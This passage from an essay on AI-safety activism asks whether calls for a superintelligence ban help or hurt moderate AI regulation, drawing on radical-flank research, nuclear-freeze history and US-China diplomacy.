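None of this shows that the companies would have been gentler if nobody had called for a ban. Many of them had commercial reasons to oppose SB 1047 and would presumably have used a different insult. A demanding bill failed and a milder one then succeeded, which looks a little like radicals helping moderates, except that the demanding bill was itself moderate.

Violence is the more serious risk. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat it linked to a man who had been active in StopAI. The group disowned him and said it was committed to nonviolence. If someone were hurt in such a case, it could shape public opinion of the movement more than years of petitions, and research on violent flanks gives moderates little reason to expect a benefit.

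### What seems to decide the sign

The political scientist Devashree Gupta (2002) proposed conditions under which radicals help moderates, and Rooney (2024) applies them to the NAACP and the Black Panthers in *Harmony in Discord*. Outsiders have to see that the movement is divided, and the moderates have to be willing and able to set themselves apart from the radicals. The government or company under pressure also has to be vulnerable enough to want a deal and able to bear the concession.

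AI campaigns don't clearly meet the condition about division. The Future of Life Institute organizes the call to prohibit superintelligence and also lobbies for a treaty on autonomous weapons. ControlAI wants a prohibition but asks British politicians to support regulation. Pursuing both goals through one organization saves effort, but it lets an opponent say, fairly accurately, that the people behind the narrow rule want a much broader one. A narrow rule sponsored by arms control experts or military officers with no position on superintelligence would be harder to attack this way.

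The Austrian experiment suggests that moderates gain by criticizing radicals, but criticism can also hurt moderates in AI, many of whom think the ban's supporters may be right about the danger. They can honestly disagree about whether a ban is achievable or well designed. If they call its supporters hysterical, though, they undermine their own case for safety rules.

A moderate offer also has to be ready when pressure peaks. In 1983 Aspin's group had specific changes to the American position that it wanted in return for its votes for the MX missile. The Stockholm Initiative also had 22 proposals ready, but it had no votes that the nuclear powers needed. For AI, lawmakers in Washington could copy state laws such as SB 53 on short notice. The United States and China have prepared much less together, and have not publicly defined the incidents their new channel is meant for.

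Finally, protest works on governments that fear their voters. Reagan faced an election in 1984, whereas the Soviet leadership could wait to see whether Western protesters would stop the new missiles without any Soviet concession. When the protesters failed, it left the talks. A strong campaign for a ban inside the United States might likewise push Washington towards an agreement with Beijing while giving Beijing a reason to hold out for more. Conditional demands like ControlAI's reduce Beijing's incentive to hold out.
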